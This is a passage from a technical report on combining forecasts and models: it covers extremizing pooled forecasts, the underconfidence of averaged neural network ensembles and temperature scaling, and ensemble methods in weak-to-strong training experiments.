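Logistic regression on past questions determines a, b and c. A positive c moves the pool towards the minority, and a negative c moves it away.

In both data sets c was positive, so small groups that disagreed with the majority tended to be right. On world events, the adjustment raised the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5 from 91% to 95%, and the fitted slope b rose from 3.4 to 4.8. On general knowledge, accuracy rose only from 85% to 86%. A pooled forecast can safely move further toward the majority view when no informed minority disputes it. Something other than informed minorities could explain the association between skewness and outcomes, but using a single factor still leaves out useful information.

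The method is not practical for a small pool of students. As a rule of thumb, it needs at least 30 questions with known answers and 30 forecasts per question, and skewness estimated from four students would be mostly noise.

The best reference point also differs between groups. Values of about −1 for a, 4 for b and 2 for c work well on both data sets. With no excess skewness, they turn an average forecast of 0.30 into 0.01, whereas extremizing by the same factor of 4 away from a base rate of 0.2 would turn it into 0.68. The base-rate formula assumes that everyone started at 0.2 and found evidence for the event. In the tournament, an average of 0.30 seems to have arisen more often because informed people thought the event very unlikely, while noise and less informed people pulled the average up. These two cases call for opposite corrections, and someone who knows only the base rate and the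 average cannot tell them apart.

### Factors chosen with hindsight

One objection is that researchers fitted these factors to questions whose answers they already knew. A factor tuned this way will look good on those questions even if it doesn't improve forecasts on new ones.

The scores from *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* largely answer the objection, since they come from ten-fold cross-validation. The procedure splits the questions into ten parts, fits the formula to nine and scores it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. However, the folds ignore time, so later events help to set the factor for earlier ones. Some questions also appear more than once, so copies of the same event may have been in both the training and test sets. Among the 20 events on which the skew adjustment made the most difference, three are listed twice, including whether Viktor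 Yanukovych would cease to be president of Ukraine. Because only two numbers are fitted, this can hardly explain a 38% improvement for the extremized average, but it might make the skew adjustment look slightly better than it is.

A factor derived from theory avoids the problem because it doesn't need to be fitted. The worst-case factor of up to 1.73, applied to log odds, has been tested on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

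| Pool | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts | Logarithmic score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, factor of about 1.5 chosen with hindsight | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, worst-case factor, reference point 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
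| Logarithmic pool, worst-case factor, reference point 0.36 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The worst-case extremizing factor did as well as one chosen with hindsight. Extremizing mattered less than it did in the Good Judgment Project, and less than giving recent forecasts more weight. That weighting lowered the logarithmic pool's Brier score by 0.014, and extremizing then lowered it by a further 0.005.

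Moving the reference point from 0.5 to 0.36, the share of these questions that resolved yes, improved the score further. The worst-case factor then turns a pooled forecast of 0.30 into 0.26, instead of the 0.19 it gives with 0.5. So the base rate was useful on Metaculus, unlike in the Good Judgment Project. But the 0.36 was known only after the questions resolved, and a forecaster would have had to estimate it from earlier questions.

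A stricter test is to fit the extremizing factor to the latest 100 resolved Metaculus questions and apply it to new ones as they come in. Over about 200 questions, this rolling method was only marginally better than the median and the unextremized logarithmic pool, a much weaker result than the table suggests.

One reason may be that Metaculus forecasters can see one another's forecasts. Someone who starts from the crowd's forecast and adjusts it has already used much of what the others know, which leaves less separate evidence to combine. The community's underconfidence also shrank over about five years, so an extremizing factor fitted to old questions can be too large for new ones. Extremizing is easiest to justify when forecasters work separately and nobody has already corrected their average.

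Extremizing also increases the penalty for rare mistakes. In autumn 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their probabilities as weeks passed without a deadly confrontation. In December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams had a Brier score of 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. A steady forecast of 0.15 would have scored about the same as the trained teams. Extremizing that forecast by a factor of 3 would have lowered it to about 0.005 and raised the Brier score to 0.99.

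### Pools of AI forecasters

AI forecasting bots are a closer comparison to pooled students, since many of them use the same language models. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus selected the ten bots with the best scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared them with a team of ten professionals on 99 other questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions, and a linear pool of their distributions on questions about quantities, such as the price of petrol.

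The comparison uses a head-to-head score based on the probability that each team gave to the actual outcome:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

If the bots gave the outcome a probability of 0.80 and the professionals gave it 0.84, the score would be −4.9. A score of zero means a tie.

The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer tournament, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark. But the professionals did better as individuals in the summer tournament, where four of them outscored every bot.

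Larger bot teams did worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to actual outcomes was about 11% lower than the professionals'. In spring, the top two bots together did better than the top bot alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and performance began to decline beyond that. The median of a large group depends on its typical members, so a few excellent bots cannot improve it much. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project data, five forecasters with good records did better than the extremized average of about 500 people.

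Bots may also gain less from pooling because they share models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed bot makers who responded all said that their final forecasts used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, usually alongside others. If these models make the same error on a question, taking the median of ten bots will not remove it. The maker of the eleventh-placed bot included Grok, a model from another company, because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest.

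FutureEval tests whether the bot team forecasts as well as the professional team, using a head-to-head score that combines calibration and informativeness in one number. The teams' medians are not extremized, and two equally underconfident teams could still tie. The scores therefore can't show whether a language-model pool needs an extremizing factor of 1, 1.5 or 3.

### From forecasters to students

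Tournament forecasters read different news, remember different precedents and make different mistakes, but Satopää and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves their forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Student models trained with different random seeds also have noise that averaging can reduce, so this part of the evidence probably applies to them too.

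The fitted factors are much less likely to carry over. In the partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues, if each person holds only a small part of the evidence, a factor of 3.4 for 500 people implies that any two of them share about 29% of their evidence. The figure is rough because the tournament's factor also corrects for random error and applies to a slightly different average. Four students trained on the same labels might share 90%, which would give a factor of only 1.08. If their pooled probability is 0.80, the right correction raises it to 0.82. The tournament's factor would raise it to 0.99, implying a 1% risk of error instead of 18%.

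Tournament organizers also learn the true answer to every question they score. They used hundreds of these answers to fit slopes and constants, and to identify the best five people or ten bots. A trainer with only weak labels could run the same regressions, but would be treating the supervisor's wrong labels as correct answers. If the students had learned to predict those labels well, the fitted factor would make the pool more confident in the supervisor's mistakes.

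## Experiments on the calibration of neural network ensembles

Averaging the probabilities of several neural networks usually improves accuracy but lowers confidence, so the average of individually calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. In one image-classification experiment, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.1 percentage points for individually calibrated networks and 13.2 for their average. Averaging the same networks uncalibrated, then correcting the average with one fitted parameter, gave an ECE of 3.4.

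A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random initial weights and usually with the examples in a different order. Each network gives a probability for every class, and the ensemble's prediction is normally the average of these probabilities, which is a linear pool with equal weights. Students trained on one supervisor's labels with different random seeds are also a deep ensemble, except that their labels are weak.

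Early studies found that deep ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. The single networks in those studies were overconfident, and averaging brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports the same pattern, with lower error and ECE after averaging on every dataset. However, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, noticed that their image classifiers were often slightly underconfident. Averaging lowers the confidence of such networks further, and Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, warn that averaging does not reliably calibrate them.

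### Why the average is underconfident

A classifier's answer is the class to which it gives the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that when an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence is never higher than their mean confidence. Suppose the ensemble's answer is "cat". Each member gives "cat" at most the probability it gives its own answer, so the average probability of "cat" is at most the average of the members' top probabilities. It is lower whenever a member gives another class a higher probability than "cat".

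Accuracy usually moves in the opposite direction, because the networks make some different mistakes, and when one member is wrong, the others can outvote it. The table shows an invented case with three members and 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | Number | Members' confidence | Members' accuracy | Pool's confidence | Pool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all agree | 500 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
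| Hard, all agree | 200 | 65% | 77.5% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Hard, split two to one | 300 | 65% | 56.7% | 55% | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 77% | 84% |

Each member is calibrated, with 475 of 500 answers correct at 95% confidence and 325 of 500 at 65%. On questions where the members disagree, two assign the pool's answer a probability of 65% and the third assigns it 35%, which averages to 55%. Overall, the pool is underconfident by 7 points because its average confidence is 3 points lower than the members' and its accuracy is 4 points higher.

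Wu and Gales show that if the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, and the pool's confidence matches its accuracy, then the pool cannot be more accurate than its average member. A pool of calibrated networks that improves on their average accuracy must therefore be underconfident. This underconfidence does not show up in overall class frequencies, because averaging preserves them.

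### The original experiments

The usual correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. On yes-or-no questions, a temperature of 0.5 is the same as extremizing by a factor of 2.

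In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) tested ensembles of 30 networks on small sets of labelled images. They trained the networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions. Networks trained this way tend to be underconfident even before averaging.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Single accuracy | Pool accuracy | Single ECE | Pool ECE | Pool ECE after temperature scaling |
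|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 1,000 | 66.5% | 70.7% | 7.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 5,000 | 46.8% | 55.3% | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, eye images | 5,000 | 61.3% | 64.4% | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Imagenette, photographs in 10 classes | 1,000 | 78.7% | 80.9% | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 500 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |

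Pooling improved accuracy and worsened calibration on all five datasets. The pools still had better Brier and logarithmic scores than single networks, so someone looking only at those scores could have missed the calibration problem. A small pool is enough to worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 7.3 for one network to 12.4 for four and 13.9 for fifteen.

Mixup is not necessary for the effect. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks without it on the full CIFAR-100 training set of 50,000 images. The Brier scores in the next table add up the squared errors for all 100 classes.

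| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The first two rows resemble the early studies, since the networks were overconfident and averaging reduced the ECE. But averaging seems to have made the pool underconfident. The single networks' mean confidence was at most 70.8 + 9.8 = 80.6%, and the pool's could not be higher. Since the pool's accuracy was 78.4%, it was overconfident by at most 2.2 points on average, so its ECE of 5.9 points must include some underconfidence. The best temperature for the pool was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, which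 also suggests underconfidence. A lower ECE after pooling can therefore mean that overconfidence has given way to a smaller underconfidence.

Calibrating each network before pooling more than doubled the pool's ECE, from 5.9 to 13.2, and worsened both of its proper scores. If the pool was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 65%, compared with about 71% for its members. About 6 points of the calibration error would then come from the pool being less confident than its members, and about 8 from it being more accurate.

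Wu and Gales found effects in both directions on CIFAR-100, using four architectures and pools of ten networks.

| Architecture | Single accuracy | Pool accuracy | Single ECE | Pool ECE | Pool ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

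LeNet, a small network from 1998, was nearly calibrated on its own, and averaging the probabilities of several LeNets quadrupled the ECE. The two DenseNets were overconfident, and averaging lowered their confidence by about the right amount to remove most of the error. Whether an ensemble needs correcting therefore depends on its members' calibration as well as on how much they disagree.

One weak member can also badly damage a pool's calibration. With equal weights, a pool of the three stronger architectures had an accuracy of 83.5% and an ECE of 3.3. Adding LeNet left the accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.3%, but raised the ECE to 15.5. LeNet's uncertain predictions lowered the pool's confidence but rarely changed its answer. When Wu and Gales fitted the weights to labelled data, LeNet's weight fell to about 2%. A pool of students of very different ability could have the same problem without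 a noticeable drop in accuracy.

### Tests from 2025

In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared calibrating networks separately with calibrating them as a group. The table gives the ensemble's ECE when they set aside 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | Networks in the pool | No correction | One temperature per network | One joint temperature |
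|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| NCI1 chemical compounds | 4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Covertype forest data | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AG News articles | 8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Calibrating each network separately worsened the pool's calibration on three of the four tasks. In a related experiment with the same settings, single news classifiers had an ECE of 4.5 and their uncorrected average had 2.0, so averaging offset much of their calibration error. If each network is corrected first, there is no overconfidence left for averaging to offset, and the pool becomes underconfident.

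The errors are much smaller than in the 2020 experiments. The CIFAR-10 pool was right about 96% of the time, which left little room for underconfidence. The joint temperature also did not help on the chemical compounds, where the uncorrected pool did best. That test set has only 822 compounds, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 2 or 3 points by chance. Fredsgaard and Schmidt chose temperatures that minimized the logarithmic score, which does not guarantee a lower ECE.

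McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found the same underconfidence in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations. Each network predicted which of four equally common ranges an index of Pacific temperatures would fall into, for every month up to two years ahead.

The members were well calibrated, but each ensemble had a higher ECE than almost all of its members. The ensembles were underconfident, especially in short-range forecasts. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had worse Brier and logarithmic scores. The worse scores came partly from training each network on all 24 forecast ranges at once. Ensembles of ten networks trained for a single range beat all their members on all three measures, although they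 were still underconfident.

McAfee and Barnes corrected the main ensembles by fitting a separate temperature for each forecast range. The ensembles' ECE was then within the range of their members' ECEs, and the loss in short-range scores disappeared. The uncorrected ensembles were already fairly well calibrated by ordinary standards, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the need for a large correction.

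### Calibrating before or after averaging

Calibrating each member first means fitting a temperature for each network on labelled examples that the network did not train on, then averaging the corrected probabilities. Each network can have its own validation set, which the other networks can train on. This saves data, but the procedure does not correct the underconfidence that averaging adds.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' probabilities before adjusting them with a temperature. The trainer raises each averaged probability to the power 1 ÷ temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the pool gives three classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the pool's prediction and accuracy stay the same. Fitting the temperature requires labelled examples that no member trained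 on. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting it on the training set instead, but this did not produce better-calibrated models.

A joint temperature applies the same correction to every network before averaging, with the value chosen to give the average the best score. This makes each network slightly overconfident, so that their average is close to calibrated. Choosing the value requires labelled examples that none of the networks trained on.

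Temperature scaling the networks before averaging their probabilities can change the pool's answer, even if they all have the same temperature. Suppose three networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30. Their average is 0.53, so the pool's answer is yes. A shared temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.99, 0.31 and 0.16, which average 0.48, so the answer becomes no. A low temperature brings the pool closer to a majority vote. Applying the same temperature after averaging gives 0.57, which is still yes.

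Such changes rarely matter when there is enough validation data. In the experiments of Wu and Gales, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between correcting before and after averaging. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found almost identical ECEs and logarithmic scores for a joint temperature and one fitted after averaging, though they compared the two with only one random seed. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports little difference in the logarithmic score on CIFAR-100, though applying the temperature before averaging was slightly better in most cases. Choosing the temperature by the pool's score matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging.

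Fitting a temperature to too few labelled examples can do harm. Rahaman and Thiery used only 50 on CIFAR-10 and still reduced the ECE from 13.9 to 4.9 on average, although the result varied a lot between validation sets. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried 50 CIFAR-10 images, and a joint temperature worsened the pool's average logarithmic score from 0.129 to 0.544. Their pool was wrong only about 4% of the time, so 50 images would contain about two mistakes, too few to tell how confident the pool should be. With 250 images, the score was back to 0.129 and the ECE fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

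Accuracy can also fall. With about 33 chemical compounds for validation, the pool's mean error rate was 19% without correction, 25% with a joint temperature and 31% with one temperature per network. Averaging before applying a temperature would have prevented this, because a temperature applied to the pool cannot change its predicted classes. This order is therefore the safest choice when true labels are scarce.

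| Method | Can it change the answer of the plain average? | Labelled examples needed | Typical effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate each member, then average | Yes | A separate or shared validation set for each member | Often leaves the pool underconfident |
| Average, then calibrate | No | Examples that no member trained on | Usually corrects most of the error |
| One joint temperature before averaging | Yes, but rarely with enough data | Examples that no member trained on | Similar to averaging first |
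| Average the logits | Yes | None, unless a temperature follows | Depends on the members, with little direct evidence |

A single temperature is only an approximate correction. In the invented case above, a temperature of 0.5 turns the pool's 65% into 77.5%, as needed. But it also turns 95% into 99.7%, although the pool is right on only 95% of those questions. Wu and Gales address this by fitting six temperatures for different ranges of the pool's confidence. For the Wide ResNets, this reduced the ECE to 1.2, compared with 1.8 for a single temperature. For LeNet and DenseNet-121, six temperatures did slightly worse than one. Fitting six temperatures also requires enough labelled examples in each range.

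Training can correct some of the pool's miscalibration. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training all the networks at the same time, when the pool's validation score stopped improving, instead of stopping each at its own best point. The networks trained longer and were generally less well calibrated individually, but the pool had fewer errors and a better logarithmic score. Its ECE improved on three of the four tasks and stayed about the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit.

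### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Averaging the networks' logits and then converting the mean into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool. A shared temperature has the same effect whether it is applied before or after averaging, because dividing every logit by a number also divides their mean by it. Separate temperatures change the networks' relative influence, since a network with larger logits has more effect on the mean.

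With three or more classes, the logarithmic pool can be more confident than any member, as in the earlier example of the monster under one of three beds. But on yes-or-no questions, its probability always lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities, so it can still be underconfident.

Averaging logits instead of probabilities can also change the predicted answer. If three networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.15, averaging the probabilities gives 0.48 and averaging the logits gives 0.66. Averaging the logits gives the confident network more influence, so whether the change helps depends on whether that network's confidence is justified.

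In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions. The ensembles combine networks that use different kinds of input, such as sound and video. Averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest accuracy, and calibrating each network before averaging gave results in between. Calibrating dissimilar networks separately can therefore help by giving each a more appropriate influence on the average, even if the averaged probabilities then need calibration too.

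For more similar image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that averaging logits was only marginally more accurate than averaging probabilities. They regard averaging probabilities as more general because logits can have arbitrary scales. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) still describe the choice as an open question in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*. These comparisons mostly concern accuracy, so they don't justify trusting the confidence of averaged logits without testing it.

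### When the data change

A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for unfamiliar data. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks became more overconfident on images less similar to their training set. Their pools needed temperatures below 1, which raise confidence, so the correction might worsen calibration on unfamiliar images.

Averaging followed by temperature scaling still worked in a test on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.7, compared with 6.6 for single networks and 15.1 for their plain average. This is good evidence that the method works when the data change moderately, because the noise lowered the pool's accuracy only from about 71% to 65%. A larger change could still make the same temperature too aggressive.

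The El Niño forecasts show how that might happen. McAfee and Barnes tested their ensembles on simulations of a warming climate to the end of the century. The members predicted less well from about the middle of the century, yet in forecasts more than about ten months ahead, their probabilities became slightly more extreme on average. The members also disagreed more, which increased the benefit of pooling. McAfee and Barnes fitted their calibration temperatures on simulations of 1850 to 1949, so those temperatures do not account for the later change in the members' confidence. A forecaster could at least use the growing disagreement as a sign that the data had changed, because measuring it requires no labels.

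Calibrating members before combining them may still be useful when some are more robust to distribution shift than others. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard model with a more robust one after calibrating each on in-distribution data. On in-distribution data, this was about as accurate as averaging the raw logits or fitting weights for the two models. On shifted data, it was more accurate than other uses of the same validation set. This gain in accuracy does not ensure that the combined probabilities are calibrated.

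### True labels in training and calibration

The researchers used true labels both to train all these networks and to fit the temperatures. Students of the same weak supervisor share more of their errors, so averaging their probabilities is likely to raise accuracy less. If the students also agree more often, averaging will lower their confidence less. The averaged probabilities could therefore need a weaker correction than those of the image classifiers, or the opposite correction if the students are confident in mistakes they learned from the supervisor.

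Fitting a temperature to weak labels would not ensure good calibration, because it would match the ensemble's confidence to its agreement with the weak supervisor rather than to its accuracy.

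## Experiments on combining models in weak-to-strong training

Most weak-to-strong experiments that combine models combine the supervisors, which usually improves the labels more than the students trained on them. Few experiments seem to directly test combining several students of one supervisor. The clearest example recovered 93% of the performance gap, but its published description doesn't show how much of that came from combining the students. Almost all the results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the combined probabilities are calibrated.

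### The original experiments

In their December 2023 study at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. For the language tasks, they trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and used its predicted probabilities to label the other half. The table gives the PGR from training on weak labels with no special technique, and the effect of the best technique they found for each task.

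| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of ever larger students helped, especially the largest |
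| Predicting which chat reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the chats added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on language benchmarks, but less on chess. The results on chat preferences were the most worrying for OpenAI's purpose, because developers use models of human preferences to train assistants.

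Students also picked up their supervisors' errors during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true answers often rose at first and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, choosing the stopping point with true answers instead of weak labels would have raised PGR by about 0.10, but a trainer who has only weak labels cannot do this.

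Burns and colleagues say that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but they don't report the students' calibration. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Errors that students copy and errors they outgrow

To find out which label errors matter, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model produced for science questions. The supervisor classifiers used only some of the features and the student classifiers used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. These students did little better than their supervisors.

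They then replaced the supervisors' labels with true answers and flipped some at random until the error rate was the same as before. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third test, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. Students in a pool would probably share those mistakes.

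Fine-tuned language models gave similar results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, for example by flipping the answers to the longest questions. Students learned that pattern much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence stating the supervisor's label. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so this test could resemble human supervision more closely than the main experiments do.

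How often a student agrees with its supervisor shows how many errors it has copied. For yes-or-no questions,

share of errors copied = ½ + (agreement − student's accuracy) ÷ (2 × supervisor's error rate)

For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 80%. The student has copied 0.5 + 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or 58%, of the supervisor's errors. With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. In a few of the most successful cases with the confidence loss, agreement was lower than the student's accuracy, so the student copied fewer than half of the errors.

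### Averaging weights and multiplying probabilities

Burns and colleagues briefly tried two other ways of combining models. In one, they kept a moving average of the student's parameters during training, which did not improve on plain fine-tuning. Because this method averages successive versions of one student, the result is only weak evidence about averaging the predictions of separately trained students.

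The other approach was to combine the supervisor's probabilities with the student's own to make a new training target. When the target was the product of the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescaled to sum to one, the student did better than with plain fine-tuning on two language tasks, but worse than with the confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product gave no improvement.

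An example suggests why the product worked better. Suppose the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.80 and the student currently gives it 0.05.

| Training target | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Weak label | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.31 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.17 |

The product adds the two models' log odds, while the geometric mean averages them. With the product, a student that confidently disagrees with a label therefore gets a target close to its current answer. The geometric mean always lies between the two predictions, so each round of training moves the student closer to the label, and a student that fitted every such target exactly would end up copying its supervisor.

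Multiplying the two models' probabilities can make the target overconfident, though. If both models give 0.80, the target is 0.94. That increase assumes the models have independent evidence, but the student learned from the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues did not report how the product affected calibration.

### Supervisors that vote

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested whether a group of supervisors produces better students than a single supervisor. They used GPT-2 models and yes-or-no science questions. Their main method was bagging, which trains each supervisor on its own random sample of the labelled data, drawn with replacement. They combined the supervisors by majority vote and by averaging their probabilities. They also trained 13 classifiers on different internal layers of a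 single model. The table gives the accuracies.

| Supervisor | Supervisor | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 small models | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One medium model | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 medium models | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of a medium model | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |

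Pooling 17 small supervisors raised the accuracy of their labels by 2.8 percentage points. Among students trained on the pooled labels, the medium student gained 1.9 points, the large student 1.2 and the XL student nothing. All three were slightly less accurate than the pooled supervisors, so using the labels directly worked better than training a larger model on them. With medium supervisors, the students were more accurate than the pool, but pooling improved their accuracy at most half as much as it improved the accuracy of the labels.

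Sang and colleagues think the XL student gained nothing because it was too far ahead of its supervisors. Another possible reason is that large students already smooth out much of the variation between supervisors, as Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest. This would also explain why the students of the 13 layers gained almost nothing, even though those layers gave the most accurate labels in the table.

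These differences are small for a test of 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, where each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. A single small supervisor's accuracy also varied, from 66.1% in the first experiment to 68.5% in a second with a similar setup, which is almost as high as the 68.9% of the 17 pooled models.

The second experiment tested boosting, which trains supervisors one after another, with each focusing on the examples earlier ones got wrong. One version, AdaBoost, raised the supervisors' accuracy from 68.5% to 68.6%, while the XL student's fell from 68.5% to 67.6%. Gradient boosting raised the supervisors' accuracy to 69.5%, but the XL student's fell to 67.9%. The later supervisors were poor, and the third AdaBoost model was right only 52% of the time. The results for both bagging and boosting include accuracy but not calibration.

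### Boosting that helped

*EnsemW2S* adapts AdaBoost to language models that write out their answers. It trains up to five supervisors in sequence on the same labelled data, concentrating on the words, or parts of words, that earlier supervisors got wrong. To label a new question, it takes a weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities for each next word. A supervisor's weight is

ln((1 − e) ÷ e) − ln((1 − e₀) ÷ e₀)

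where e is its error rate on the reweighted training data and e₀ is the error rate of the model before fine-tuning. If e₀ is 0.4, a supervisor with an error rate of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98 and one with 0.3 gets 0.44. A supervisor no better than the original model would get no weight, and training stops before adding it.

The main experiments use Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters as supervisors and one with 7 billion as the student. In the random splits, the supervisors produce weak labels for questions like those they trained on. In the hard splits, they train on easy questions and label hard ones. The student also trains on the true labels used to train the supervisors, so the table includes a student trained only on those labels. ARC contains science questions, Quartz contains questions about how quantities affect each other, and Math-MC contains multiple-choice mathematics questions.

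| Test | One supervisor | Pooled supervisors | Student, no weak labels | Student of one supervisor | Student of pooled supervisors | Student, true labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| Quartz, random | 81.3% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-MC, random | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
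| Quartz, hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Math-MC, hard | 33.0% | 37.0% | 49.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

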